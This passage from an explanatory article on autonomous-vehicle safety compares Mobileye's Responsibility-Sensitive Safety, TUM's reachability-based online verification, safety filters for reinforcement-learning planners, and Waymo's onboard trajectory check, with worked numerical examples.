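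Choosing a value for pedestrian speed is harder. IEEE's review of earlier research includes averages of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. Someone standing a metre from the car's path would reach it in two-thirds of a second at 1.5 m/s and in less than a tenth of a second at 12.4 m/s. All these speeds are possible, so whoever sets the limits has to consider how often each occurs, even though RSS removes probabilities from the car's moment-to-moment decisions.

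*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits from recorded behaviour. This is better than guessing, but longer recordings tend to contain higher top speeds, and someone must still decide which extremes to ignore.

The standard has spread well beyond Mobileye. Its working group published guidance on applying it in April 2025 and an amendment covering more situations and road users in May 2026. IEEE (2026) lists Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia among the voting members, but not Mobileye. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, China has gone further with an industry standard that uses RSS itself to define minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

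### People the car cannot see

RSS also handles occlusion through assumptions. The car must allow for a road user in any hidden place, moving at any speed considered reasonable. At a blind junction, it must approach slowly enough to cope with a hidden car travelling at the assumed top speed, but it need not allow for one going twice as fast.

A vehicle ahead can hide a stationary one, then swerve around it at the last moment. Guarding against this at 30 m/s would require a gap of about 45 metres even with braking at 10 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often follow much more closely. RSS therefore lets the car assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is false, the car must do what it can once the obstacle comes into view.

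The 2017 proposal lets a self-driving car assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not suddenly come out in front of it. Under that assumption, the Waymo's speed on 24th Street in Santa Monica would have been acceptable however many children were nearby. In its current account of the rule, however, Mobileye gives a crowded school drop-off zone as an example of where people drive extra carefully, and says automated cars will have to make similar assumptions.

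The mathematics is compatible with both positions because the limits can vary by place. A designer could assume that hidden pedestrians outside a school may run at up to 4 m/s, and that those beside a fast road will stay on the pavement. But a fixed limit makes the car respond very differently to similar dangers. With a limit of 4 m/s, it prepares fully for a child running at 3.9 m/s and makes no further allowance for one running at 4.1 m/s, even if the faster child is almost as likely.

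### What Mobileye does with it now

Mobileye still uses RSS to govern its cars' driving decisions and treats perception separately. It argues that perception has a right answer, since a car either is or isn't there, whereas sensible people may disagree about whether to give way. It therefore tries to make perception errors as rare as possible but aims for zero failures in decisions. That target is less ambitious than it sounds, because a decision counts as a failure only if it breaks the stated assumptions and rules.

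Mobileye wants regulators to define reasonable risk. Its example is a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides, where a car prepared for a child on a fast electric bike would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. Mobileye says no human drives that slowly there. That is probably true, but it is an argument about what people tolerate, which the formula cannot settle.

The question will soon matter on more roads. Mobileye (2026) says its driving system is in more than 60% of the vehicles with valid Level 4 testing permits in Germany. In a separate announcement, Mobileye (2026) said it plans to run its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027.

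### Blameless but not necessarily safe

Some early critics suspected that RSS was designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that good judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. Under RSS, a car with a green light must not drive into a vehicle stuck in the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a collision. Shashua also challenged critics to find a crash where fault under RSS would differ from common sense. Mobileye had found none among 37 crash types that cover 99.4% of about six million American crashes.

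That is useful evidence about blame, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes an RSS car would avoid. The 2017 proposal contains a case where a car would not be to blame for a crash even though it could have done more to prevent it. A pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed, and it is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop, but a considerate driver who noticed her looking at her phone would slow down.

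The fifth rule, on avoiding crashes that others cause, answers part of the objection. But its evasive manoeuvres lack the guarantee that the distance rules provide, because they rely on a simple forecast that the other road user will carry on as before. The rule also forbids the car from choosing a lesser collision over a worse one. Shashua argues that a car cannot judge severity reliably, since there may be a baby in the back seat of the vehicle it chooses to hit. This concern is fair in moving traffic but much less convincing when a car could scrape an empty parked van instead of hitting a child. Shashua accepts that society could change the rule.

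RSS is also limited because it compares the car with only one other road user at a time. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the danger began with a collision between a Nissan and a pedestrian. A pairwise check need not respond to such a collision until the other vehicle or the pedestrian threatens to enter the car's own path, which may be too late.

Mobileye has since added a second requirement. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) say that a system must avoid unreasonable risks and also fail no more often than human drivers. The addition is sensible, and it is notable because in 2017 the same researchers called attempts to guarantee safety from accumulated mileage naive.

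### Large gaps and impatient drivers

A 56.5-metre gap in busy traffic tempts other drivers to pull in. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it, about 26 metres remain between that car and the one behind. Because the danger arose from the first car's sideways movement, RSS does not require the following car to brake hard unless a collision is otherwise likely. The following car can slow down gently, but at 2 m/s slower than the traffic it needs about 15 seconds to restore the gap, and another driver may pull in before then. *Vision Zero* (2019), a Mobileye paper, argues that provable safety need not reduce the flow of traffic, but its guarantee against accidents assumes that everyone follows the rules.

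*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) tested a safe-distance rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Just over half of drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the rest broke it only slightly. The rule may differ from the RSS formula, and the recordings contain some perception errors, but the result suggests that a car that always kept a safe distance would often be more cautious than the drivers around it.

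One response is to fit the parameters to human driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers limits on braking and acceleration from recorded trajectories, partly to avoid excessive caution. The resulting distances should be closer to what other drivers expect, but they may also reproduce the human habit of following too closely, which is a large part of the problem RSS was meant to solve.

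Braking harder also shortens the gap, and automated cars can often brake more effectively than people. At 8 m/s², the gap in the example is 1.3 seconds, which would look ordinary on a motorway. Harder braking seems the best answer to cut-ins, as long as the road is dry and the car behind can also stop.

### Wet roads and missed vehicles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters should change on wet or icy roads. *VLM-CASE* (2026) does this by capping the automated car's assumed braking at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ falls to 0.3, a plausible value for packed snow, the car can brake at only 2.9 m/s². The gap in the example then grows from 56.5 to 78 metres, if the car ahead might still brake at 8 m/s².

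The method also adds a margin for poor visibility, equal to (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α, where v is the car's speed, o rises from 0 to 1 as the view ahead improves, and d₀, τ and α are settings. With invented values of d₀ = 2 metres, τ = 0.5 seconds and α = 1, the margin would be 6 metres for a car travelling at 20 m/s with o at 0.5. These corrections are sensible, but they make the formula depend on perception in two more places, because a vision-language model has to judge the conditions.

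Keeping a minimum distance doesn't help if the system fails to detect the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot then guarantee even its first rule. IEEE standard 2846 likewise excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in recorded driving data where perception missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames, during which an RSS check would have had no vehicle to measure the distance to. By the study's measure, avoiding the vehicle by braking alone would have required 10 m/s², the maximum deceleration considered, but a gentle lane change would have been enough.

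Wrong information can be as harmful as missing information. In Tempe, a distance check based on Uber's mistaken predictions of Elaine Herzberg's path would probably have allowed the car's speed until about 1.5 seconds before the impact.

Mobileye relies on redundancy to prevent such errors. Its 2017 design uses two-out-of-three voting, as in the pedestrian-detection example from Werling and colleagues, but its calculation allows for subsystems that tend to fail together. Let p be the highest chance that any one subsystem misses a danger, or reports a false one, in an hour of driving. The chance that the combined system makes either mistake in an hour is at most 6cp², where c measures the tendency to fail together and equals 1 if the subsystems fail independently. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, this limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target of one in a billion. Developers would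 then need about 100,000 hours of data to test each subsystem, instead of a billion hours to test the whole system.

But if c is 10, the result is 6 × 10⁻⁹, which misses the target. Two subsystems would then fail together about once in a billion hours, so 100,000 hours of data would almost certainly contain no example. Testing can establish p at reasonable cost, but c has to come from engineering arguments.

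## Checking each planned path against everything others could legally do

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety compares a car with one other road user at a time. A method from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) calculates every place that any nearby road user could reach without breaking the traffic rules. The car may follow its planned path only while it has an escape route that avoids all those places. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) sets out the mathematics and most of the tests.

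Like RSS, the check works with any planner, because it needs only the proposed trajectory, a map and a list of surrounding objects. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested an earlier form of the check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Pek, earlier checks could reject an unsafe plan but might leave the car without a safe alternative.

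### Where everyone could be

A road user's reachable set is all the places it could occupy at a given time. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, it will have moved at least 15 − ½ × 8 = 11 metres and at most 15 + ½ × 3 = 16.5 metres. If it brakes as hard as it can, it stops after about 14 metres, so the lower limit stays there while the upper limit keeps growing.

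| Time from now | Least distance | Greatest distance | Greatest distance if it never exceeds 16.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 m | 16.5 m | 16.2 m |
| 2 seconds | 14 m | 36 m | 33 m |
| 3 seconds | 14 m | 58.5 m | 49.5 m |

The range of possible positions is 5.5 metres long after one second, 22 metres after two and 44 metres after three. Planners typically plan about 10 seconds ahead to give a smooth ride. By then the possible positions of a few vehicles can cover the whole street, and almost any plan would overlap with them. A car that had to verify its whole plan before moving would therefore rarely be able to start.

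Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Pek takes most of the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Vehicles may not reverse in their lane, leave the road or move into a lane meant for the opposite direction. They must stay below the speed limit multiplied by a margin for speeding, 1.2 in the test drives. On a 50 km/h street that gives 16.7 m/s, the cap in the last column of the table. Pedestrians may walk along the edge of the road but must cross it at roughly a right angle.

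The most important rule is that drivers behind the automated car must keep a safe distance from it. Without this rule, if the automated car braked to a stop, the set of positions that a car following 20 metres behind at 15 m/s could reach would cover the automated car within two seconds, and no emergency stop in traffic could pass the check.

Fresh measurements also narrow the prediction. If the car ahead has held its speed for a second, it is now 15 metres further on, and one second later it will be between 26 and 31.5 metres from where it started. The original prediction for that moment was 14 to 36 metres.

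The software calculates where other vehicles could go using a simplified model that can move more freely than a real vehicle. This saves computing time and, if anything, makes the set of places they could reach too large. Leaving out a traffic rule also makes the set too large, which makes the ride less comfortable but not less safe. Including a rule that people often break makes the set too small, because it excludes places where somebody may well be.

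Pek calls the resulting standard legal safety. A plan is legally safe if it is "provably collision-free with any legal behavior" of other road users. A car following such a plan is guaranteed not to cause a collision while others obey the listed rules, but another driver can still hit it from behind.

### A short plan with an escape attached

The software repeats the same cycle several times a second:

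1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The software computes the reachable sets of everyone nearby.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which a safe escape is still certain to exist. The part before that moment is the safe part.
4. From the end of the safe part, it computes a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves to avoid all the sets. This must finish in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
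5. If both parts are ready in time, the car stores them and starts on the safe part. Otherwise, it keeps to the pair it stored in the previous cycle, including the fail-safe trajectory if it gets that far.

Suppose the automated car is 25 metres behind the car in the table, also at 15 m/s, and its fail-safe trajectory brakes at 4 m/s². It would need 15² / (2 × 4) ≈ 28 metres to stop. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes immediately and stops after 14 metres. The automated car can therefore hold its speed for a time t, provided that

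15t + 28 ≤ 25 + 14

which gives t of about 0.7 seconds. The intended trajectory may be 10 seconds long, but the software approves only 0.7 seconds of it, followed by braking. If the car ahead keeps going, the next cycle finds the same gap and approves another 0.7 seconds, so the passengers never feel the braking. If the gap shrinks to 14 metres, t falls to zero and the car has to brake.

The escape can change partway through a manoeuvre. A car pulling out to pass a stopped delivery van can at first brake or steer back behind it. Once the car is alongside the van, the nearest safe place is its own lane beyond the van. If getting there takes 4 seconds, an oncoming car at 16.7 m/s could cover 67 metres. The software would reject the move unless the oncoming lane was clear for at least 67 metres beyond the point where the car returns to its own lane.

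### Why the car always has a way out

Pek proves this by induction. At the start the car is parked, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay parked. Suppose that in some later cycle it has a verified safe part and a fail-safe trajectory. If the software verifies a new pair in the next cycle, the car has a new fail-safe trajectory, and otherwise it uses the old one.

The old escape still works because the old sets covered everything other people could legally have done in the meantime. In the example, the new range of 26 to 31.5 metres lies inside the old range of 14 to 36 metres, and it would have done so whatever legal move the driver ahead had made. The car therefore still has a verified escape, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

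The requirement about the final state is also essential, because an escape that ended with the car still moving towards a junction would only postpone the problem. The stored trajectory also covers some software faults. If the planner crashes or the check takes too long, the car still has a plan to carry out.

### Tests on a track and in Munich traffic

Pek put the method into a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 tests on a fenced track, with foam dummies and simulated road users. In one series, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side without reacting to a foam car in its lane. The check let the planner drive until the last safe moment and then stopped the car. In other tests, the car swerved around a vehicle that had cut in and braked, and around a pedestrian who walked into its lane. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using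 Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report that verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three of these scenarios.

More complicated scenes were too dangerous to stage, so Pek recorded three in Munich traffic and ran the software on the recordings. At a junction, the car was due to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. For about three seconds the check could not rule out a collision, because a cyclist was in the way and an oncoming car might arrive before the turn was complete. The software stopped the car short of the junction, then approved the turn as soon as the cyclist had passed. In a lane change, the fail-safe trajectory at first led back into the original lane in case a car behind sped up, but the car never needed to use it.

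Pek also repeated the left turn with a planner that ignored all other road users. The car still turned safely, but at one point it braked at 6 m/s². The check can prevent a bad planner from causing a crash, but a smooth ride depends on a good planner.

The best evidence about everyday driving comes from four trips along a 17-kilometre route in afternoon traffic. A human drove, and the software later checked whether the car could still escape safely after holding the driver's current steering and acceleration for 6 seconds. The worst trip had 101 failures in 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek examined each failure by hand.

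| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Failure of the program that computes escapes | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area to park | 7 | No |

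A failure rate of 1.64% over the 21-minute trip means that a check failed about every 12 seconds on average. There were fewer separate incidents than that, because failures tend to come in runs, and all seven in the last row came from one parked vehicle. But the longest unnecessary intervention would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in under two seconds because someone ahead was turning into a parking area, and the driver behind would not have expected the slowdown.

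In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff said that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. That claim seems too strong for the prototype, because more than half of its interventions were unnecessary. Most of these had a known cause, though, and adding right-of-way rules would remove a third of all the failures. The 26 cases of following too closely are harder to fix, because the driver was keeping a distance that is normal for people but too short by the software's standard.

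In this traffic, predicting the sets took 20 milliseconds on average and planning an escape took 16. A car at 15 m/s travels about half a metre in those 36 milliseconds. Because the workload grows with the number of road users, Gruber and Althoff propose in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* to start with a quick, coarse calculation that errs on the side of caution and refine it if there is time left.

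Pek also studied comfort, with 31 people in a driving simulator. They steered through five dangerous motorway scenes while adaptive cruise control handled the speed, once with the safety check and once without. They felt significantly safer with the check in four of the scenes and significantly more comfortable in three. But the version with the check also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary cruise control lacked, and this may explain part of the improvement. The simulator also didn't move, so participants saw the view tilt when the car braked but did not feel the braking, which is a serious weakness in a study of comfort.

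### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the sensors detect every object as soon as it comes into view. In the Munich study, the software also placed phantom obstacles at the limits of the sensors' range, 150 metres ahead and 100 metres to the side. Phantom obstacles can make a car drive very slowly. The method in *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024) therefore tracks hidden stretches of road over time and relaxes the safety limits when the car has better information about them.

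The software must correctly identify the type of each object it detects, because the type determines which rules apply. When Uber's system in Tempe mistook Elaine Herzberg for a vehicle, a reachable set restricted to a lane would have excluded the path she was taking.

People also break the rules. When the software detects a violation, it drops that rule for the person concerned and enlarges their set. By then the stored escape may no longer be safe, as Pek acknowledges. In the third Munich recording, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then stepped into the road. The rules in the software forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so by default his set would not have included his step into the road. Pek removed that rule for him beforehand, and the check then slowed the car in time. On a real street, some other component would have had to predict that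 he might cross, and the method was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

The limits on movement can also be wrong. In the track tests, pedestrians were assumed to walk no faster than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Pek bases the top speed on a standard for factory workers. A child running into the road at 3 m/s, as the girl in Santa Monica may have done, would be outside the set from the start. A higher limit would cover the child, but the car would again have to drive more slowly.

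Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, because it assumes that other people follow traffic rules. Its advantages are that it covers everyone in the scene at once, allows for swerving as well as braking, and includes an escape manoeuvre planned before anything goes wrong.

Map errors can make the car too cautious or put it in danger. The vehicle that left the mapped area made the car too cautious, because the software could no longer determine which lanes applied and allowed for the vehicle driving anywhere. A map that showed a two-way street as one-way would be dangerous, because the sets would not include oncoming traffic.

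The automated car may also fail to follow its own escape route. In the track tests, it strayed from the planned position by up to 2.25 metres. The 2.2-metre-wide car had about 0.7 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so a sideways error of that size would take it well into the next lane. Pek suggests building escapes out of short, precomputed manoeuvres for which engineers have already worked out the largest possible error. In early trials with 16,000 of these manoeuvres, allowing for the errors sometimes meant that the car might leave the road.

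Pek proved that the mathematical method is correct, but did not prove that the prototype's code is. The escape-planning program's 14 failures were harmless because the car would have fallen back on its stored trajectory, but a bug that approved an unsafe plan would be dangerous.

### Filtering a planner that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning especially needs such a check because the network learns by trial and error, and some of the actions it tries are dangerous. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to filter these actions. All three use a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

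Suppose a network assigns a probability of 60% to changing lanes to the left, 30% to staying in lane and 10% to changing lanes to the right, but moving left is unsafe.

Masking removes the unsafe action before the network chooses. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

Here π is the network's original probability for each action, and the sum runs over all actions a′. The network now stays in lane with 75% probability and moves right with 25%.

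Under replacement, the network chooses first. If it picks the left lane, the software substitutes a safe action, which can be a fail-safe manoeuvre or a random choice from the safe options. With a random choice, the car ends up staying in lane 60% of the time and moving right 40%.

Projection replaces an unsafe action from the network with the closest safe one. It suits actions that vary continuously. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² but only braking at 1 m/s² or harder is safe, the car brakes at exactly 1 m/s². A car filtered this way often drives at the limit of what the check permits, which may be safe but could easily alarm a passenger.

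The methods also differ in how many safe actions the software must find. Masking works well only if the software can quickly find most of them, since a network that may choose from just one or two cannot learn much. Replacement needs only one. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fail-safe manoeuvre the only practical choice in complicated scenes where there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions.

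They compared the three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe throughout. Replacement performed best on average, even though it is simple to build. Performance improved further when the network lost some reward each time the filter stepped in, presumably because the network learned not to propose unsafe actions. Neither task requires predicting other people's behaviour, so the ranking may differ for driving.

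Pek tested masking on a simulated motorway with about 50 other vehicles, in ten runs of a little over eight minutes each. Every 3.5 seconds, the network chose whether to stay in lane, move left or move right. With the mask, it had no collisions and averaged 17.3 m/s, against a target of 19.5 m/s. Without the mask, the same network crashed in nine of the ten runs, between 30 and 412 seconds after the start.

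That result is weaker evidence against learned planners than it looks. The network was rewarded only for keeping close to its target speed, and because the mask blocked every unsafe action during training, it was never trained to avoid collisions itself. Pek counts this as an advantage, since the network learns faster when it doesn't have to learn safety as well. But it also means that the car depends entirely on the filter. If the filter misses a vehicle, the planner has no training in how to avoid it. A network trained with a penalty for needing the filter might do better in that situation. Because the filter could miss something, it would be worth testing driving networks with it switched off.

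### World models that software can verify

All these filters need a model that covers everything relevant to safety, including the uncertainty. Krasowski and colleagues state that safety cannot be proved without one. In the Munich method, people wrote the model by hand. A learned planner may have a much richer world model, but it consists of millions of numbers that proof methods cannot yet handle.

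Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes training systems to build world models that software can analyse formally. As a system learns to predict its surroundings, it also builds a simplified model with clearly defined states. A model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of states, tests this model against a written requirement such as "always avoid collisions". The system also estimates how much the simplified model differs from reality and updates that estimate as it gathers data.

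In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has mostly used the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracked the model's reliability would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would stay out until it had better evidence.

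For a situation the model doesn't cover, Delgrange suggests that a large language model could write a small program describing how the surroundings work. The model checker would test the program and return any counterexamples for the language model to fix. This could catch contradictions, but it can't catch an omission that is consistent with everything else, so a program that leaves out forklifts will pass a test for collisions with them.

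The estimate of the model's error is therefore the most important part, and small errors add up quickly. Suppose a learned model's probability for any event is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step. Over 3 seconds, at ten steps a second, the error in the predicted chance of a collision could reach 3 percentage points. Even if the model checker proved that the chance in the model was below one in a million, this would prove only that the chance on the real road was at most about 3%, though the true risk might be far lower.

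Delgrange presents a research agenda rather than a working system, and acknowledges that existing estimates of model error are too conservative and often assume that the data do not change. The proposal also relies on the system gathering more experience wherever its model is weak. A warehouse robot can do this at walking pace in an empty aisle, but a car can't explore what happens when it passes close to children, so most of its evidence would have to come from recordings and simulation, which also have gaps.

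## Waymo's onboard check on its learned driver

The verifiable world models that Delgrange proposes are still a research goal, but Waymo already carries passengers in cars that a learned model drives. Waymo relies on a second onboard program to catch the model's bad trajectories. It has described this program only in outline and has published no proof for it like the one behind the Munich method.

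The design Waymo described in December 2025 runs two neural networks side by side. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are sets of numbers whose meaning the network has learned. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works from camera images and supplies hints about unusual scenes. Waymo uses it only for hints because the company considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning.

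Both networks feed a third, the World Decoder. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road, proposes trajectories for the car and produces "signals for trajectory validation". A separate layer, which Waymo described in August 2026 as independent and "AI-based", then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

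Waymo trains the compact "student" networks in its cars to reproduce the behaviour of "teacher" networks that are too big to run on board. The check therefore also has to catch any mistakes that this compression introduces.

### Why the check needs objects and lanes

Engineers can't write a rule that checks an embedding for collisions, because they don't know which of its numbers represent a cyclist's position. With an explicit list of objects, a program can find a collision by comparing coordinates. For example, it can detect that the trajectory puts the front of the car 12 metres ahead in one second, and that the cyclist is predicted to be at the same spot at that moment.

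Some physical limits don't depend on the scene. Taking a bend with a 10-metre radius at 12 m/s, for example, requires a sideways acceleration of 12² / 10 = 14.4 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road. Checking a trajectory against traffic law requires the most information, including where the lanes and stop lines are and which light applies to the car.

According to Understanding AI, explicit objects also let engineers test the encoder separately before the car goes out, by checking whether it finds every object they know to be in a scene.

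Traffic law is difficult to enforce as a hard limit. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped van, so the checking layer can't reject every trajectory that breaks a written rule. It needs exceptions or some way to judge the situation. That may be why Waymo uses reinforcement learning in the layer, along with reasoning inspired by generative AI. But the layer itself needs more checking as it relies more on learned judgement.

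### What Waymo has not disclosed

Neither of Waymo's descriptions gives the share of trajectories the layer rejects, the number of bad ones it misses or the number of good ones it wrongly rejects. They also leave out what the car does after a rejection. It might use the planner's next choice, brake in its lane or follow a stored escape trajectory like the one in the Munich method. These options carry very different risks when a lorry is close behind.

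A rejection rate would mean little without the other figures, since a low rate could reflect either a good planner or a lax check. Engineers could test the layer better by feeding it trajectories they know to be dangerous and counting how many it rejects. Pek ran similar trials on a small scale with a deliberately bad planner.

False alarms also matter, because the check would create a new danger if each one made the car brake hard. As an invented example, if the layer checked ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejected one in a million, each car would have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 3,000 cars on the road would have more than 100 an hour.

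Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and safety case programmes against industry standards and best practice. A safety case is the structured argument that the cars are safe enough to deploy. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound process for assembling evidence, but it is no substitute for test results on the onboard check itself. Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence about the safety of the whole system, but it can't show how much the check contributes.

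### Errors that the driver and the check share

Suppose the planner proposes one dangerous trajectory every 100,000 miles and the check misses 1% of them. If the two fail independently, one dangerous trajectory gets through every 10 million miles. But suppose a tenth of the planner's errors come from mistakes in perception that the check also relies on. When the encoder fails to detect a child, the planner sends the car through the place where she is standing, and the check detects nothing there. All of those errors get through, so the rate rises to about one every million miles.

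In general, if the planner makes r errors per mile, a share s of them come from shared perception and the check misses a share m of the rest, the rate of uncaught errors is

r × [s + (1 − s)m]

The table gives the average distance between uncaught errors, still with one planner error every 100,000 miles.

| Share of errors from shared perception | Check misses 1% of the rest | Check misses 0.1% of the rest |
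|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million miles | 100 million miles |
| 1% | 5 million miles | 9 million miles |
| 10% | 920,000 miles | 990,000 miles |

Making the check ten times better cuts the number of errors it lets through tenfold in the first row, but hardly at all in the last. Over 200 million miles, the 1% check would let through 20 errors if it shared no perception with the planner, and about 220 if a tenth of the errors were shared. All these figures are invented, and Waymo's real ones could be far better.

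It is unclear how much Waymo's onboard check shares with its planner, because Waymo doesn't specify whether "independent" means separately written code, a separate computer or separate sensor data. Waymo does say that explicit objects and road features make onboard validation possible, and that the decoder supplies signals for it. The check therefore seems to depend at least partly on the model it is checking. It may also use sensor data directly, which would make it much more independent.

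A check could, for example, use raw lidar measurements instead of the list of objects to test whether anything solid is in the space the car is about to enter. It wouldn't need to identify the obstacle, so confused labels like those in the Uber crash wouldn't matter. But it might also stop the car for spray or a drifting plastic bag, and it would still miss anything in the lidar's blind spots, such as the one beside the Cruise car that hid most of the injured woman.

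The layer and the driver may also be wrong about the same rare events if they learned from the same recordings, as with the groups of networks described earlier. Waymo's simulator and its Critic, a program that looks for bad driving in recordings and simulations, come from the same foundation model as the driver. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". That risk remains if the Critic has the same errors as the driver. Crashes and passengers' complaints are valuable partly because they come from outside this system.

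### The case for a single network

Waymo's rivals doubt that its separate parts are worth having. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason like humans. Waymo says it tried a purely end-to-end system and found that it did not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo also describes gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it is driverless as a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads that remark as aimed at Tesla.

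Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, made the opposing case in a post that *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces. He concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. But he argues that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. In a single network, he says, the corrections made during training flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (quoted in Teslarati).

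Modular systems do lose information about uncertainty at the boundaries between modules, which is a strong reason not to make the driver rely only on a simplified list of objects. Waymo's driver doesn't, because embeddings also pass between its parts. This loss is no reason to avoid giving such a list to a separate check.

Tesla itself seems to think its work on checking is unfinished. Unsigned notes on an October 2025 talk by Elluswamy, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list "interpretability and safety guarantees" among the main challenges of going straight from pixels to control. According to the notes, the system must turn about 2 billion pieces of input into two outputs, steering and acceleration, and Tesla's fleet can supply 500 years of driving data a day, most of it boring.

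Wayve, a London company that has raised $2.8 billion (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026), argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. But Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. Wayve has also written about training an "emergency reflex", which might draw on other types of sensor. If these parts work separately from the main network, Wayve's design is closer to Waymo's than it appears from the public argument.

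Other companies also put safety limits outside the learned driver. Nvidia runs a conventional safety system alongside its end-to-end one. Mobileye combines its distance rules with perception subsystems that vote, which addresses shared errors more directly, as long as the subsystems rarely fail together. *Commit2Drive* (2026), a paper on planners that combine vision, language and action, finds that in research, too, developers use training to encourage consistent behaviour but get their guarantees mainly from rule-based programs outside the planner.

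### A geometric check that needs no training

Part of a checker's work may not need AI. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, built a check with no learned parameters for a driver that uses a single front camera. A neural network first turns the camera images into two kinds of map, one of the drivable road and one of the space that vehicles will occupy at each moment. The check then does the following:

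1. It simulates how the car would actually follow the proposed trajectory.
2. At each step it looks up five points on the maps, the car's four corners and its centre. A point off the road or inside another vehicle counts as a violation.
3. It measures the smallest clearance along the way.
4. If there is a violation, or the clearance is 0.4 metres or less, the driver proposes a second trajectory. The car switches to it only if it has fewer violations, or equally few and at least 0.4 metres more clearance.

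Yu and colleagues compared this geometric check with learned checkers on the same pairs of trajectories from 12,146 recorded scenes. The geometric check raised the average driving score, about 91 out of 100, by 0.30 points, and the best learned checker by 0.26. They then gave a learned checker the same maps and 66,385 labelled examples, but it still did no better than the geometric check. Each trajectory took about 30 milliseconds to check on an ordinary processor.

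This is good evidence that a developer need not train a network to work out whether two shapes overlap, but it doesn't show that the check is good enough for a real car. Yu and colleagues also tested the check with correct information about the scene, on 5,300 trajectories from scenes where the driver had failed. Its alarms were nearly always right, but it caught only 63% of departures from the road and 79% of collisions. It missed some of the others because it used a coarse grid and five points per car. The maps also leave out traffic lights and lane directions, and the traffic in the recordings did not react to the car.

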